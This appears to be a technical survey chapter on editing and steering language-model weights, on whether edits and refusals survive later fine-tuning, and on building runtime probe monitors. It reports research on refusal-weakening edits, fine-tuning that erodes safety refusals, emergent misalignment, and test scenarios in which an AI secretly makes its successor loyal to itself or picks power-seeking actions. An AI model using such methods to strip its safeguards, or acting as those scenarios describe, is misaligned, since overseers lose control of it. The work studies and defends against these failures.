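A fact concerns one subject, unlike a direction such as brevity, which can affect any prompt. *Locate-then-edit* methods treat the last matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a lookup table. The earlier part of the block turns a subject's name into a vector $k$, the *key*, and the matrix returns $Wk$, the *value*, which carries information about the subject. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, uses this idea in MEMIT, a method that can change thousands of facts at once.

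MEMIT first locates the layers that matter with causal tracing, which disrupts the model's processing of a subject and then restores parts of it to see which ones bring back the right answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, this pointed to feed-forward layers 3 to 8. To make the model answer that Michael Jordan plays baseball, MEMIT searches for a vector that makes it say "baseball" when the vector replaces the activation at the last token of Jordan's name in layer 8. The required change is then split equally among the six layers. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of it, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on.

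Within a layer, let the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ be the keys and desired values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ those of everything the layer should go on recalling. MEMIT chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises the total squared error,

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

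$R$ is the difference between the desired values and the current ones. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so Meng and colleagues estimate $K_0K_0^{\top}$ from a sample of text. The inverse keeps the change small along directions where the old keys have large components.

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, drop the second error term and instead restrict the change to the *null space* of the old keys, the set of directions that no old key uses. They compute a projection matrix $P$ with $PK_0 = 0$ and apply $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$. Then

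$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 = V_0$$

and the old keys return exactly what they did before. Two further terms in the objective keep the change small and protect facts from earlier rounds of editing.

A two-dimensional example shows the idea and its drawback. Suppose the only old key is (1, 0) and $W$ has a single row, so each value is one number. Any change of the form (0, $c$) leaves the old value unchanged. To raise the value at a new key (0.6, 0.8) by 1, $c$ must be 1.25. If the new key is (0.96, 0.28), which is closer to the old one, $c$ must be about 3.6, and if the two keys coincide, no permitted change works. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same problem in real models, where the projection weakens an edit whose key overlaps heavily with existing ones.

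The guarantee is also only approximate in practice. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) report in *BetaEdit* that the keys of ordinary text usually spread into every direction, which leaves no null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions that the old keys barely use as if they were empty. If the old key above were replaced with the pair (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), the method would ignore their small second entries, and the change (0, 1.25) would shift the two old values by about 0.06 in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B and found that it kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. They report that their own method, which restores the penalty on disturbing old keys, remains effective after 10,000 edits.

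Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in Llama3-8B, 100 at a time. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of them and MEMIT on 65.7%. But the edits also affected answers about related subjects. The model preferred the true answer to 89.5% of these questions before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit's proof covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those of related subjects. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores. They found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and that large numbers of edits weakened both the model's general ability and its refusals. *ALOE* (2026) tested older methods on two Llama models, and MEMIT lost almost all its effect over a long series of edits. A developer who patches a model every week therefore has reason to worry about accumulated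 edits, though one who makes a single edit for brevity has little.

### Subtracting two fine-tunes

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a study from the MATS research programme, finds a direction among the weights themselves. The team instructed a model to show a trait, such as flattery, while answering simple questions, and then instructed it to show the opposite. They removed the instructions and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA adapters. If $W_0$ holds the original weights and $W_+$ and $W_-$ those of the two copies, the weight vector and the steered model are

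$$w = (W_+ - W_0) - (W_- - W_0) = W_+ - W_-, \qquad W' = W_0 + \alpha w$$

The subtraction cancels the weight changes that the two fine-tunes share. If one moved a pair of weights by (3, 2) and the other by (−1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). The shared shift of 2 might come from the format of the questions, which is unrelated to the trait. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

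The main comparison was with *persona vectors*, directions in activation space that also come from contrasting instructions. The team trained both methods on the same narrow questions, then tested them on inputs less like the training data than those in earlier evaluations. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on flattery in these tests. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. The team also steered models towards "evil" and gave them multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. Activation steering carried over less well than weight steering when the models answered directly, and when they reasoned first, their final choice more often didn't match their reasoning.

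Weight steering also reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. In one experiment, the team trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems in which the suggestion was always wrong. A model that had learned to trust the user would fail. Weight steering away from flattery again worked better than activation steering. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on school mathematics problems that it should never refuse, and tried to preserve its refusals using a few blatantly harmful questions. They then tested it on harmful requests in the style of mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusals, but activation steering based on the same questions did not. However, mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly far, so a developer who controls the training may not need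 weight steering for this.

The same vector can serve as a check on training. Narrow fine-tuning on bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes a model behave badly in general, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The team took the change $\Delta$ that a fine-tune had made to the weights and compared it with an "evil" weight vector $w$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Delta, w) = \frac{\langle \Delta, w \rangle}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

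which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With a few exceptions, the score separated fine-tunes on misalignment datasets from fine-tunes on control datasets, and nobody had to find a prompt on which the model misbehaved. A developer could run this test before release, when a runtime monitor has no live traffic to read. But the team doubts that one possibly unreliable number for "evil" gives developers much to act on. The score may reflect only the kinds of misalignment that people already recognise, and it would miss bad behaviour that arises from a model's reasoning at run time without a matching change in its weights.

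The steering results are also limited because the tasks were simple, the main comparison covered a single activation method, and the tests for side effects were narrow multiple-choice questions. A reader who tried a rough replication on a small model commented on the post that weight steering did better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight methods that act on activations.

### What each kind of change can express

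If the changes are small, editing weights and steering activations can have nearly the same effect. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out where the two differ. They consider a layer that outputs $x + WF(x)$, where $x$ is the input carried by the skip connection, $W$ is the layer's last matrix, and $F$ is the processing before it. Changing $W$ affects only the processed part, $WF(x)$, while steering after the addition changes both parts together.

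In one dimension, let $W$ = 1 and let $F(x)$ equal $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A weight edit changes $W$ to $\alpha$, and steering multiplies the sum by $\beta$:

| Change | Output for $x$ = 2 | Output for $x$ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 |
| Weight edit | 2 + 2$\alpha$ | −2 |
| Steering | 4$\beta$ | −2$\beta$ |
| Both | $\beta$(2 + 2$\alpha$) | −2$\beta$ |

Suppose the goal is to keep the first output at 4 and move the second to −6. The weight edit cannot move the second output, and steering cannot move it without also moving the first. Combining them, with $\beta$ = 3 and $\alpha$ = −1/3, achieves the goal. Retraining the weights inside $F$ would give the weight edit more freedom, but only if $F$ can learn to pass its input through unchanged.

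Adila and colleagues tested trained steering adapters, small add-ons that adjust the activations after each layer. The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the full model and came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. Training weights and activations together worked poorly at first because both learned the same thing, so the team forced them to use different directions. With that constraint, the combination was best or tied for best in five of nine pairings of model and task. Its extra expressive power didn't always help. In one of the other pairings, it scored 59.3%, while a plain LoRA adapter of similar size scored 64.3%.

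The near-equivalence fails for large changes. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts an adapter into an activation vector by measuring how fast a layer's activations change as the adapter is switched on. For a single adapter at strength $s$, the error from treating that rate as constant is at most a constant times $s^2$, so doubling the strength can quadruple the error. The rate also differs between prompts, so a single steering vector has to use the average. This may help explain why weight steering did better on unfamiliar inputs, since a weight edit's effect on the activations depends on the input, while a fixed vector adds the same change each time.

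### Checking for side effects before release

A developer should first check that the edit works beyond the prompts used to build it. Meng and colleagues rephrase the question ("What sport does he play professionally?") and ask about similar people, such as Kobe Bryant, to check that the answers about them haven't changed. They also check that the text is fluent, because a model that repeats "baseball baseball baseball" would pass a test that only checks for the word. The equivalent tests for an edit that makes answers brief are new topics, prompts with and without the instruction to be brief, and requests that need a long answer, such as a full contract.

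Other checks test for damage elsewhere. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this at three levels: other contexts that need the same words the edit targeted, KL divergence on random text, and performance on ordinary text and standard benchmarks. Using several measures matters because they can give different results. In Zhu and Khalili's test on Llama-2-7B, the quadratic correction and a linear one had almost the same divergence from the original model (0.006 and 0.005), but their average errors in predicting ordinary text were 2.41 and 2.13. Refusals are also worth checking, even when the edit is unrelated to safety, because Suresh and Hariharan found that editing facts weakened them.

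If a model will receive more than one edit, the developer should repeat all the tests as the edits accumulate. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* applies 100 edits in three different orders without restoring the original weights. It tests the earlier edits and general performance after 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 edits. The final tests should use the exact file that users will run. Glass and colleagues warn that quantization, which they did not test, may damage an edit at least as much as fine-tuning does, so a developer who ships a quantized model should quantize it before testing.

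## Testing whether a weight edit survives later training

Testing an edited model does not show how it will behave after further training. A customer may fine-tune it on support conversations, or the developer may teach it a new skill for the next release. To find out whether the edit will last, the developer has to run that kind of training and measure the behaviour again.

### Preservation

The test compares three versions of a model: the base model, the edited model, and the edited model after fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues run all three on the same prompts and compute *preservation*, the share of the edit's effect that remains. For average answer length $L$ it is

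$$P = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{edited}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that the answers are as long as they were before the edit. A value above 1 means that the later training has pushed the model further in the edit's direction, and a value below 0 means that it has pushed the model past its starting point in the opposite direction.

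Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 169.8 tokens before the brevity edit, 85.1 after it and 70.2 after fine-tuning. The edit shortened them by 84.7 tokens, and after fine-tuning they were 99.6 tokens shorter than the base model's, so $P$ = 99.6/84.7 = 1.18 and the edit's effect had grown. Similar training erased the effect in SOLAR-10.7B, whose answers went from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 after the edit and 128.2 after fine-tuning, which gives $P$ = −1.7/54.4 = −0.03.

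Preservation and the tolerance test from the first section can give different results. A developer who wanted Llama's answers to stay within 10 tokens of 85 would reject the fine-tuned model because it moved by 15 tokens, even though its $P$ is above 1. Qwen3-14B's answers went from 30.8 tokens to 17.1 after the edit, then back up to 26.8 after fine-tuning. Its $P$ is only 0.29, but it would pass the tolerance test because fine-tuning moved it by 9.7 tokens. Preservation is useful for comparing edits across models, but the tolerance test is better for deciding whether to ship a particular model.

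### Five models and two kinds of training

Glass and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They made two edits to each, the brevity edit and one that weakens refusals of harmful requests, and then trained all the weights in one of two ways. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce example answers, and they used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has the model write its own answers and reinforces those that score well with a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer.

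Average answer length, in tokens:

| Model | Base | Edited | After SFT | $P$, SFT | After RLHF | $P$, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
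| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

Share of 100 harmful requests refused:

| Model | Base | Edited | After SFT | $P$, SFT | After RLHF | $P$, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 8% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 3% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.98 |
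| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 10% | 0.89 |
| Mean | 90% | 6% | 61% | 0.31 | 7% | 0.98 |

The differences between models are too large to be noise. The 95% confidence interval for SOLAR's brevity edit after SFT is −0.18 to 0.10, while Llama-3.1-8B's is 1.12 to 1.24. When Glass and colleagues repeated one RLHF run five times, the refusal rate stayed between 13% and 16%. A developer therefore has to test each model separately.

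Edits appear to survive RLHF better than SFT in these tables, but Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the data and settings differ. About 0.1% of OpenOrca's answers are refusals, or roughly 260 in this sample, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them. The RLHF run used prompts without example answers, so it discouraged harmful answers only through low scores from the reward model. SFT also ran for 1,024 steps at a learning rate (which sets the size of each step) of $10^{-5}$, while RLHF ran for about 420 steps at $10^{-6}$. SFT with fewer steps or a lower learning rate might have preserved the edits too.

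Glass and colleagues conclude that the more later training works against an edit, the more the edit fades. OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that call for long answers, and on average SFT preserved less of the refusal edit than of the brevity edit. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly by varying the share of opposing examples. SOLAR also fits the explanation poorly, since it lost its brevity edit completely even though few examples called for long answers.

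The test is more informative with a fourth model, the base model given the same fine-tuning without the edit. RLHF alone shortened the unedited models' answers from 107.8 tokens to 95.9 on average. Edited and unedited models differed by 47.1 tokens before RLHF and by 36.5 afterwards, or 77% as much, although mean preservation is 1.03. The behaviour has fully survived, but part of it now comes from the training rather than the edit. Glass and colleagues report no such control for brevity after SFT, so the Llama models' scores above 1 may partly reflect short answers in OpenOrca. They do report one for refusals after SFT, where the unedited models went from refusing 90% of harmful requests to 94%.

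### How behaviour returns while the edit stays

The simplest explanation for a lost effect would be that training had undone the edit. To check this, Glass and colleagues looked at the edited matrices. For a matrix $W$ and the edit's direction $d$, the length of the vector $d^{\top}W$ measures how strongly the matrix can write along $d$. The *vector recovery ratio* is the share of the lost or added length that fine-tuning restores:

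$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{fine-tuned}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{base}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\top}W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

If the length was 10 before the edit, 2 after it and 2.08 after fine-tuning, then $\rho$ is 0.08/8, or 0.01.

Over all 20 runs, $\rho$ averaged 0.004, so fine-tuning restored only about 0.4% of what the edit had changed, and no run reached 2%. After SFT, the refusal edit had lost 69% of its effect on behaviour, but its average $\rho$ was 0.010. The loss of effect on behaviour had no significant correlation with $\rho$.

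A stricter measure asks how much of the edit the later training cancelled. Let $E$ be the change that the edit made to the weights and $U$ the change that fine-tuning made. The cancelled share is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

It averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. Fine-tuning did change the weights along $d$, almost three times as much as along a random direction. But in the runs where Glass and colleagues could compare the new pattern with the one the edit had removed, the two were nearly at right angles.

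Later training can fully restore a behaviour while leaving the edit almost intact. As a toy example, suppose the strength of a behaviour is the sum of 10,000 weights, and an edit changes one of them from 1 to 0. If training then adds 0.0001 to every weight, the sum returns to its old value, but the edited weight is still only 0.0001.

A real network may recover the behaviour by reusing circuits it already had or by building new ones, and Glass and colleagues did not trace which. They also measured only the edited matrices, and their measures would miss a reversal that worked through several layers in combination. They suggest that $d$ may no longer control the recovered behaviour. If so, repeating the edit would not remove the behaviour, but they have not tried this.

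Only a behavioural test can show a developer that the edit still works, because the edit can be present in the file without working. Where the operator controls the running model, Glass and colleagues recommend steering at run time instead of editing the weights, because the operator can recompute the direction after each update. A monitor that reads activations similarly needs to be rechecked after each update.

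### Edited facts under fine-tuning

Factual edits give a cleaner test of accidental damage, because ordinary training data rarely contradicts them. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They edited models with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, described in the previous section, and with MEND, which trains a second network to compute edits. They then trained the edited models on commonsense questions or on questions that need several facts at once. For this training they used full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, which is a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately.

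In the largest drop they highlight, LoRA training on commonsense questions reduced AlphaEdit's success rate from 93.23% to 50.45% after 1,000 edits to Llama2. With 100 edits, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35 percentage points and MEMIT's by 10. The model mattered as much as the editing method. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of AlphaEdit's 1,000 edits to 24.36% in Llama2, but only from 99.31% to 98.98% in GPT-J.

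A success rate can hide changes in individual edits, so Cheng and colleagues also define an *edit flip ratio*:

$$\text{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

Suppose 90 of 100 edits work, and fine-tuning breaks 20 of them but makes 8 of the other 10 work. The success rate falls only from 90% to 78%, but the flip ratio is 22% (20 of the 90 edits that worked). The highest reported flip ratio is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J followed by LoRA fine-tuning.

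The published flip ratios do not always match the published success rates. In one GPT-J test, MEMIT's success fell from 100% to 99%. Every edit had worked beforehand, so the flip ratio should be 1%, but the reported figure is 6.82%. In another test, success fell by 66 points, but the reported ratio is zero. The definition is worth adopting, but these values need to be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

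In a few cases fine-tuning raised the edits' success rate. Full fine-tuning of GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, raised the rate for MEMIT's 1,000 edits from 77.85% to 81.22%, even though the training data was unrelated to them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made in one batch can interfere with each other, and that erasing one can let another take effect. In their example, an edit was meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The edited model answered "United States", and after fine-tuning it answered "English". Practice at answering questions could also have taught the model to name a language when asked for one, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

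When an edit fails, the model often does not return to its old answer. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning the model said London. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited a model to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2%. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, the most probable answer was "Intel", at 24.7%. Preservation measures a behaviour only along a line between its old and edited values, so it would miss this kind of failure. A test of edited facts should count the old answer, the new answer and all other answers separately.

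Edits were also lost despite the model's high confidence in them. Wen and Zhang compared edits with facts the model had learned in pretraining. Just after editing, the model gave its edited answers a probability above 99% and its pretrained answers about 60%, but the pretrained facts survived better. After Llama3-8B was trained on instructions and answers, it kept 37% of the edits made with ROME, a predecessor of MEMIT that changes a single layer. It kept 63% of the edits made by fine-tuning one layer on the new fact, and 82% of those made with MALMEN, a method like MEND. The rate for MALMEN was about the same as for pretrained facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining teaches a fact through many different phrasings, while an edit usually relies on one.

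### Why AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile

AlphaEdit stores new facts in directions that the model's old keys barely use. Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can therefore overwrite those directions without increasing the training error. Their argument is reasonable for LoRA, which adds $BA$ to the weights and normally initialises $A$ randomly. For an unused direction $n$, the product $BAn$ is usually not zero, and nothing in the training data corrects it.

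The argument is weaker for full fine-tuning. In plain gradient descent, the change to a matrix is a sum over the training examples,

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_i \delta_i k_i^{\top}$$

where $k_i$ is the input to the matrix, $\delta_i$ is the error signal at its output and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If no training input has a component along $n$, then $\Delta W n$ is zero and nothing overwrites the edit. Actual training uses more complicated update rules, and its inputs may well use directions that AlphaEdit treated as empty.

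Training can also break an edit by changing the input to the edited matrix, even if the matrix itself stays the same. In the previous section's example, the edit (0, 1.25) raised the value at the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1. If training changes an earlier layer so that the same name now produces the key (0.8, 0.6), the edit adds only 0.75. The same problem affects any method that ties a new fact to a particular key.

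### Which layers to train

The two studies appear to conflict on whether leaving the edited layers untrained helps an edit survive. Wen and Zhang advise training layers away from the edit. They edited a single layer of GPT2-XL, then trained five consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. The edit survived worst when they trained the layers around it, and better when they trained layers further away. When they edited layer 1 and trained only the layers after layer 40 of 48, edited facts lasted as well as facts learned in pretraining.

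Cheng and colleagues report that training only the non-edited layers removes more edits than training all layers. They attribute this to each layer having to change more when fewer are trained, which disrupts facts spread over several layers. The table gives their success rates for AlphaEdit in Llama2. The last row comes from their main results, where they trained all of Llama2's layers with DoRA.

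| Layers trained | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| All, in the layer comparison | 98% | 90.55% |
| Only the edited layers | 66% | 57.80% |
| Only the other layers | 72% | 60.30% |
| All, in the main results | 61% | 56.90% |

The two rows for training all layers should roughly agree, but they do not. The figures of 98% and 90.55% are identical to the main results for GPT2-XL, so they are probably a copying error. With Llama2's own figures, the results are no longer surprising. Training all layers removes the most edits, and freezing the edited layers preserves slightly more edits than training only those layers.

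The results still differ, because leaving the edited layers alone protected the edits well in Wen and Zhang's experiment but poorly in Cheng and colleagues'. An edit counts as successful in the latter if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model with no preference would score about 50%, and 60.30% is not much better. The most likely reason for the difference is that the "other layers" Cheng and colleagues trained include those below the edit, which supply its keys. Wen and Zhang got their best result by training only layers far above the edit. They also usually edited one fact at a time, removed training text that shared keywords with the facts, and stopped training at a fixed level of performance, whereas Cheng and colleagues had to preserve hundreds of edits in several layers.

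A developer who wants to keep a factual edit should therefore freeze the edited layers and all the layers below them, then test the result, because the layers above can still override the answer. But Wen and Zhang point out that freezing layers slows training and limits what the model can learn, and if every layer already contains edits, there are none left to train.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

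Refusals from ordinary safety training can be fragile too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For another version, first trained on 10,000 further safety examples, the share rose from 0% to 59.6%.

An earlier explanation was that the loss of safety comes from a few unusual training examples whose gradients oppose the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples that conflicted least. In a version of the model trained with 256 extra safety examples, this reduced the share of unsafe responses from 83% to 54%, so conflict makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it.

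They propose instead that the model still recognises harmful requests, and that fine-tuning disturbs the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. Their first evidence is a measure of sensitivity. For each harmful request, take the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to the weights of one matrix. The *sharpness* of that matrix is

$$\lambda = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v\cdot g_i)^2$$

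Sharpness is the average squared rate at which the log-probability changes when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, it rose 11.2-fold in a matrix of the final layer, while a similar measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. But this rise may be a result of the model becoming less likely to refuse, rather than the cause. The gradient of a log-probability tends to be small when the model is nearly certain of the answer and larger when it is not, so sharpness would be expected to rise as refusal became less likely.

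Guo and colleagues also decoded the model's intermediate activations as if each layer were the last. The score for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose higher. They then copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final activation reflects the computation of all the earlier layers and almost determines the next token. Copying it would therefore restore the refusal wherever the damage lay.

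How easily the model recovered supports their account better. Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with an apology, without any training, cut the unsafe share from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000 safety examples. A model that could no longer recognise harmful requests could hardly have recovered so easily.

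This may also explain why Glass and colleagues' unedited models kept refusing after far more fine-tuning. Their training data contained roughly 260 refusals, many more than the ten that restored refusals here, and their learning rate was a fifth as large. It also fits the return of refusals in their edited models, which only had to relearn how to act on something they could already recognise.

The damage was less specific to safety than Guo and colleagues suggest. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, where guessing would give 25%. This form of fine-tuning was harsh. With LoRA, which was much milder, the original model answered only 2.4% of harmful requests unsafely after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues tested two model families, both with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers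 can still take a simple precaution from this work by mixing some examples of the behaviour worth keeping into any later training data.

### Whether deeper training lasts longer

If behaviours added at the end of training are fragile, instilling them earlier or more thoroughly might make them last. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried instilling them during pretraining. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want.

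The test offers the model two actions, one of which serves the AI's own power or survival. For example, a model designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The ordinary model chose the bad action on 45% of questions, and the model with the extra documents chose it on 9%. On questions from textbooks that had not inspired any of the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Both models then went through SFT and a second stage that trained them to prefer the better of two answers. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the bad action on 34% of questions and the model with the extra documents on 9%.

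To test durability, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The rates of bad choices barely changed. This is encouraging, but the ordinary model's rate barely changed either, so the result doesn't show that pretraining made the good behaviour more durable. The extra training may have had little to do with these choices.

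However, when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them developed the emergent misalignment described in the previous section, and no version was consistently more resistant. Adding the good documents only in the last 1% of base-model training had a similar effect to including them throughout, with rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively after the later stages.

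The method takes much more compute than an edit, at about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor for each full run. It also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. They tested the models on choices between two written options, which is very different from an agent's behaviour over a long task.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning instead, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations in fields such as health, law and business, and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Rewarding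 general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement, so the gain came from what the training rewarded.

They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same to an earlier version from before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with trait training |
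|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training helped only a little on the health tests, which the new training targeted directly, but it did much more to stop the damage from spreading to other subjects. This agrees with Glass and colleagues' results, where behaviour changed most when the new data went directly against it.

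The comparison does not show that the traits themselves made the difference, because the weaker model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of it might make good behaviour harder to dislodge. The model with trait training also refused more often, both on the alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%) and in everyday conversations (2.7% against 1.5%). It still did better on most tests when they counted only the cases that neither model refused. Harmful prompts also affected it less. An instruction to give poor medical guidance lowered its average score on five health and mental health tests by 0.12, against 0.25 for the model with the same amount of ordinary training. But the researchers tried only harmful further training, so it is unknown how well the traits survive a customer's ordinary fine-tuning.

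None of these experiments directly compares an edit with deeper training. To do that, researchers would edit the weights of one copy of a model to make its answers short, train another copy to do the same, match their average answer lengths, and then fine-tune both on the same data. Glass and colleagues list the lack of a trained counterpart among their limitations. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer has no good evidence that training, the more expensive method, would make a simple behaviour such as brevity last longer.

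## Building a runtime monitor and testing it on new inputs

A monitor doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can add one to a finished model, adjust it every week and remove it later. Its main weakness is unfamiliar input. The developer trains it on a few thousand examples, and it can fail when users send text very different from them, even if the model never changes.

### Choosing what the monitor reads

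The most direct monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) warns that this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe needs far less computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

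Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so they contain no extra information, and an ideal reader of the same text would do at least as well as a probe. Probes are useful because real readers are slow, expensive and far from ideal.

The developer also has to choose whether the monitor reads the user's request or the model's reply. Reading the request, the feedforward option, requires predicting the reply. A monitor on the reply checks what the model wrote, but the user may already have read part of it.

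### Labelling data and training a probe

The most useful training examples are often harmless ones that look harmful. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a student's question about a famous data breach can closely resemble an attacker's. Security experts labelled examples of both kinds, and the final training set had only 3,175 items. For validation and testing, the team used ordinary traffic from a different Google product than the one that supplied the training data. A random split of one collection would not have tested how the monitor performs when the inputs in deployment differ from those in training.

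A linear probe gives each token $j$ a score from its activation $x_j$. The simplest way to score a whole prompt of $n$ tokens is to average:

$$s_j = w\cdot x_j + b, \qquad f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for a harmful example and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a harmless one. A harmful prompt with $p$ = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with $p$ = 0.1 adds 2.30.

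### Turning token scores into one score

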